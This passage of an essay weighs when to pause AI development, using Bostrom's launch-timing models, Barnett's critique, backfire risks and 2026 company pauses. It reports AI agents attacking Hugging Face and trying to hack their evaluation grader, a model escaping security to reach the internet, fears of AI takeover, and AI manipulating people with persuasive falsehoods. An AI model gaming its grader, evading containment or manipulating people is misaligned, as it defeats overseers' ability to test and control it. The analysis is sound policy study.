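Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk, safety research lowers that risk by 10% a year (which makes λ about 0.105), and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, which is far more than the hazard. Later gains shrink because there is less risk left to remove, and they fall to the size of the hazard after 29 years, when the risk is just under 1%. Humanity's overall chance of success is then 96%, compared with 80% for launching at once.

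| Yearly fall in AI risk | Background hazard | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 96% |
| 10% | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 84% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.0% | 79 years | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | none | 80% |

If the hazard never falls towards zero, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the launch is, because a civilisation that faces the same hazard forever is certain to end. But people can lower the hazard directly, for example by dismantling nuclear weapons or stockpiling vaccines, which makes waiting safer.

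Bostrom's formula for people now alive has the same structure, with a person's yearly risk of death in place of h, which is why the acceptable risk there was nearly 19% rather than 1%. Similarly, a government that puts its risk of being destroyed by its rivals at 1% a year should launch once the risk from launching falls below 8.7%, about 21 years before the best date for humanity.

Binder concluded from this that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger. If the technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, a government like this one would launch immediately. In the model, it would have launched about three years later without the technique, at a slightly higher risk. The technique does harm only if other countries would have used those three years to restrain that government.

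Binder also treats every successful launch as equally good, which leaves out F. If the future also became 0.2% less valuable with each year of waiting, the best wait in the first row of the table would drop from 29 years to 19. Nobody could measure a decline that slow, but it would matter twice as much as the background hazard.

### Why a late pause may be worth more than an early one

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom divides the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a deliberate pause between then and full deployment. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on it. Afterwards, they can run the real system in confinement, look for its failures and use it to speed up their work.

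Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He expects progress to be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, as researchers solve the easiest problems. It would then return to its earlier pace for several years and finally become very slow.

An example with invented rates shows what this pattern implies. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready. It falls by 30% in the first three months and by another 30% over the following year. After that it falls by 10% a year for five years, and then by only 1% a year. The best pause depends on what people stand to lose while they wait:

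| Who counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at the death rate Bostrom assumes | 2.5% | 15 months | 9.8% |
| People now alive, at a more realistic death rate | 1% | 3.1 years | 8.0% |
| Everyone, including future people | 0.1% | 6.3 years | 5.8% |

A fifteen-month delay would do much less good before the system exists. If the risk fell by a tenth each year, the delay would lower a 20% risk only to 17.5%. Bostrom finds that a late pause of months or a few years is often best, and that hurrying through the earlier period can even be worthwhile ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because it brings the windfall sooner.

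He adds that the world may become more dangerous when AGI is close, because systems almost as capable as AGI could spread bioweapons or help start a major war. He thinks this is another reason to keep a late pause short.

One weakness of the advice to hurry and then stop is that it requires companies to be most patient when they would gain most by going ahead. Hurrying also leaves less time for work that gets no windfall, such as making laws and treaties. A late pause is therefore good for technical safety, but much less clearly good for institutions.

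### From a date to a policy

Bostrom next supposes that the people in charge can learn how dangerous the system is by testing it. When the system first exists, the chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

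By the time of the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk to 40%. The researchers should lower their estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to about 64% if it fails. After a second test, the estimate would be about 13% if the system passed both and about 56% if it failed both.

The best policy here is to launch soon if the system keeps passing tests and to keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. In Bostrom's results, systems that start out fairly safe usually launch within a year or two, and dangerous ones launch later.

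Tests like these are crude. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten, so researchers would need many tests to tell them apart. The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't cheat. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, researchers would learn nothing from a pass, and anyone who trusted it would launch too early.

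Bostrom also warns that testing is only useful if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. One way to make this more likely is to agree on the rule before anyone has to give up a system that is already making money. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes something similar. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models do. This is a policy in Bostrom's sense, but perplexity measures how capable a model is, not how dangerous, so the policy's value depends almost entirely on the monitoring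 test.

### Whether an early pause uses up the will for a later one

If a late pause does more good than an early one, people who want a pause might save their effort for later. In an online debate about this, one reader of the *Better Futures* essays guessed that an international pause would do perhaps ten times as much good once AI could help solve the problems that motivated the pause. He thought that stopping shortly after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He also worried that an early pause without results would make a second one less likely, a danger Bostrom lists too.

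Another participant asked why there could be only one pause. An early pause could establish the inspection system and precedent that a later one would need. It could also give researchers time to make the next AI systems better aligned and more useful for the problems that matter most, so the later pause would achieve more.

The first participant guesses that a late pause would do ten times as much good as an early one, but this guess supports an early pause more than he suggests. Ignoring other downsides, an early pause is worth having unless it lowers the chance of a late one by more than ten percentage points. There is little evidence about whether it would raise or lower that chance. People would presumably be more willing to try again if the early pause ended with a working inspection system, and less willing if it ended with nothing but lost revenue.

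They also discussed whether slowing down would be better than stopping, if the total delay were the same. Slowing down gives researchers a series of slightly stronger systems to learn from, so they can correct mistakes as they appear. A complete stop keeps them working on the same system, which fits Bostrom's windfall only if that system is already close to the one that matters.

### Whether AI would help people think

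The case for pausing late assumes that AI will speed up the work people want to do during the pause. This is plausible for programming, where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. It is less clear for philosophy and long-range strategy. AI companies train their systems on huge amounts of data or on tasks with fast, easy feedback, and neither exists for questions such as what a civilisation should do with a galaxy.

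One participant in the discussion feared that by the time a late pause began, AI would be excellent at mathematics, programming, science and manipulating people, but poor at the subjects on which the quality of the future depends. Such AI could even make people worse at those subjects, because a system that is better at producing persuasive arguments than true ones can convince people of bad ideas or assure them that their own bad ideas are brilliant. On this view, people should pause early and learn how to build AI that reasons well about values before they build AI that is good at everything else.

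The other participant replied that current systems seem fairly good at philosophy and strategy. He also expected these subjects to move faster than science and technology, because they require only thinking, while scientists have to wait for experiments. He is right about speed, but faster work is only useful if someone can tell good conclusions from bad ones. A parliament that could not judge arguments about digital minds would not benefit from receiving a thousand new ones every day. Researchers could look for early evidence by giving AI systems philosophical problems that experts have settled, leaving the solutions out of the training data, and checking whether the systems find them. This would work better for errors in logic than for questions about value, on which experts rarely agree.

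### Whose values a delay would protect

Matthew Barnett, who defends faster AI because of its predictable benefits to living people, also attacks the usual impartial case for delay. That case combines Bostrom's 2003 argument that extinction is far worse than delay with the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which delay would make less likely. Barnett objects that an AI catastrophe might not cause the kind of loss that makes extinction so bad. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to create anything of value, but an AI that killed or replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, and its members might live lives as good as ours.

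If so, someone who only wants to maximize happiness in the universe has no obvious reason to prefer human control. Barnett therefore thinks that most people who make the usual case rely on an unstated, non-utilitarian assumption that the survival of the human species matters for its own sake. He compares AI replacing humans to each generation replacing the one before.

He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay on other grounds, for example by showing that AI would not be conscious or would create great suffering. He thinks supporters of delay rarely provide this evidence. Without it, we can't tell whether AI values would be better or worse than ours, and delay could entrench human values that are worse than AI's. Since the long-run effects are unclear, he would decide based on what happens to people alive now. For them, he thinks speed is the sensible choice if the risk of extinction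 is low, such as below 15%.

Some critics accept the charge and do not claim to be neutral. They value human civilisation more than whatever might replace it. This position is consistent, and it gives them a reason for delay that Barnett's argument doesn't address. But in taking it, they give up the claim that impartial concern for all future welfare is enough to justify waiting.

A utilitarian has a better answer if few possible futures come close to the best, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue. An AI whose goals came about by accident in training would then be very unlikely to aim for one of those few. Its civilisation might contain no happiness at all, because nothing in its goals required any. Humans may well fail to reach a near-best future too, but some of them care about other minds and try to help them. A utilitarian should be just as worried about handing the universe to people who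 cared only about paperclips, so the argument doesn't depend on species.

Barnett's appeal to uncertainty also counts against his view, because uncertainty about a permanent choice is a reason to learn more before making it. Suppose a future under human control would be worth 10% of the best possible future, and one under AI control would be worth either nothing or 20%, with equal odds. The two are equally good on average. But if people could first find out what the AI-controlled future would be worth, they could hand over control only if it was 20%, which would raise the average to 15%. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, that improvement would justify waiting up to about 400 years.

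Barnett's worry about entrenching human values is a fair response to this. If people would keep control whatever they learned during the delay, the knowledge would be useless. Delay could still help by giving engineers time to influence what an AI values, so that a later AI civilisation would be better than an earlier one.

His argument from the interests of people alive today is also less decisive than it seems. If the risk is 15% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's first formula supports an immediate launch, but with a death rate of 1% a year, the best delay is about six years.

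### How a pause can backfire

Even if a well-managed delay would help, a badly managed one can do harm. Bostrom lists fourteen ways this could happen, and many of them concern who ends up doing the work. If one country stops, developers may move to places with fewer rules or continue in secret. If the pause exempts national security, research may shift to the military, with more interest in weapons, less public oversight and a greater danger that someone uses AI to seize power. A treaty can also create distrust, because each country has a reason to cheat and to accuse the others of cheating. Even a failed campaign for a pause could make AI look so important that governments race harder.

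Another danger is that a pause could end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Companies might stop training large models while chips and algorithms kept improving. If those improvements tripled what a given budget could achieve each year, the same budget would achieve 27 times as much after a three-year pause. Society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. In the extreme case, the pause would last until someone could build a dangerous system on a home computer, and no government could control that.

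Politics can also hinder safety. Officials might write rules that look strict but do little except make safety researchers fill in forms. If people warn of disaster and none comes, others may stop listening. Campaigners could become extreme or even violent, and AI companies could respond by playing down the risks and shutting out the researchers who study them.

Bostrom also fears that a pause might never end. Its supporters could present it as a short break, and each new group of officials could find reasons to extend it for another year. Officials who are healthy and comfortable would have little personal reason to hurry. The system that enforces the pause could grow into a tyranny. Meanwhile, the world would still face the dangers of existing AI, and a recession caused by the pause could make people more hostile to one another.

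These dangers can lower any factor in the accounting. Secret military projects reduce S, a permanent surveillance state reduces F, and a long wait among hostile countries reduces B, the chance of reaching the transition at all. But this list covers only what could go wrong. A government can't avoid every danger, but it won't face them all at once either. A pause that countries barely enforce is unlikely to produce a tyranny, and strict enforcement leaves little room for secret projects.

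The value of a pause depends heavily on who carries it out. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, which needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But this pause can last only as long as the lead, which he puts at a few months. A government can impose a longer pause but may militarise the work or fail to lift the ban. An international agreement could stop the work from moving elsewhere, but if it succeeded, AI development could not continue in any country, so a mistake about the pause's length would be harder to correct. He sees more promise in a modest deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

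### What companies did with the time in 2026

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence about pauses. On 12 September, Amodei wrote that calls for one in 2023 had made little sense because nobody knew how to use the extra time. He compared studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to work on alignment. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

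OpenAI acted on this the same month. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard. OpenAI later said it had used the time for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It did not say in that statement how long the pause had lasted or what the work had achieved.

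Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. The company fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

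These precautions are real, but the figures mostly measure effort. They do not show how many weaknesses remain or whether the next model will have better goals. Securing a company's computers is also the easier part of the problem, because engineers know what a repaired weakness looks like.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that both the original date and the new one come only from Anthropic. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The blogger accepts that the date probably did move, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The post also criticises a new rule that Anthropic will not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable for the first 14 days after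 training it. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

The delay shows that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without collapsing, but not how much longer it could stop. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The 15-month pause in the earlier example would use up that whole lead, so no company could pause that long alone and stay ahead.

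On the impartial view, a six-week wait for everyone would sacrifice very little. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the wait would be worthwhile if it raised an 80% chance of survival by about a hundredth of a percentage point. But Anthropic's delay did not make everyone wait. If its rivals carried on, superintelligence might arrive on the same date as it would have without the delay, and the benefit would depend on whether the more careful company still had any influence over the outcome.

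Supporters of slowing down disagree about how much time is necessary. In his November essay, Amodei rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed American laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), arguing that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", even if AI speeds up safety research. Since America's lead over China is much shorter, he wants to pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

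They differ mainly on how fast the risk would fall. To cut the risk from 20% to 1% in two years, safety research would have to remove about 78% of the remaining risk each year. At 10% a year, the same reduction would take about 28 years. AI that could do most of the work of safety researchers might make the faster rate possible, but the pauses so far have been too short, and their results too vague, to show which rate is closer to the truth.

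Institutions changed a little over the same autumn. Amodei reported that, by the end of November, outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, a White House accord had recommended similar measures for the whole industry, and the United States had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Governments and companies did this in under three months, which is some evidence that even a short delay can be politically useful. But an alarming incident may have contributed more to these changes than the extra time did, and a later administration or a worried board could undo much of them.

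The pauses provide almost no evidence about F. They can show that a company can stop and what safety work it can do in a few weeks, but not whether people in 2055 would treat digital minds better or share power more widely than people in 2035. OpenAI said that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and called this one of the most consequential questions of our time. The two companies described working on security and alignment during their pauses, which would make it safer to wait for society's decision but wouldn't help society decide more wisely.
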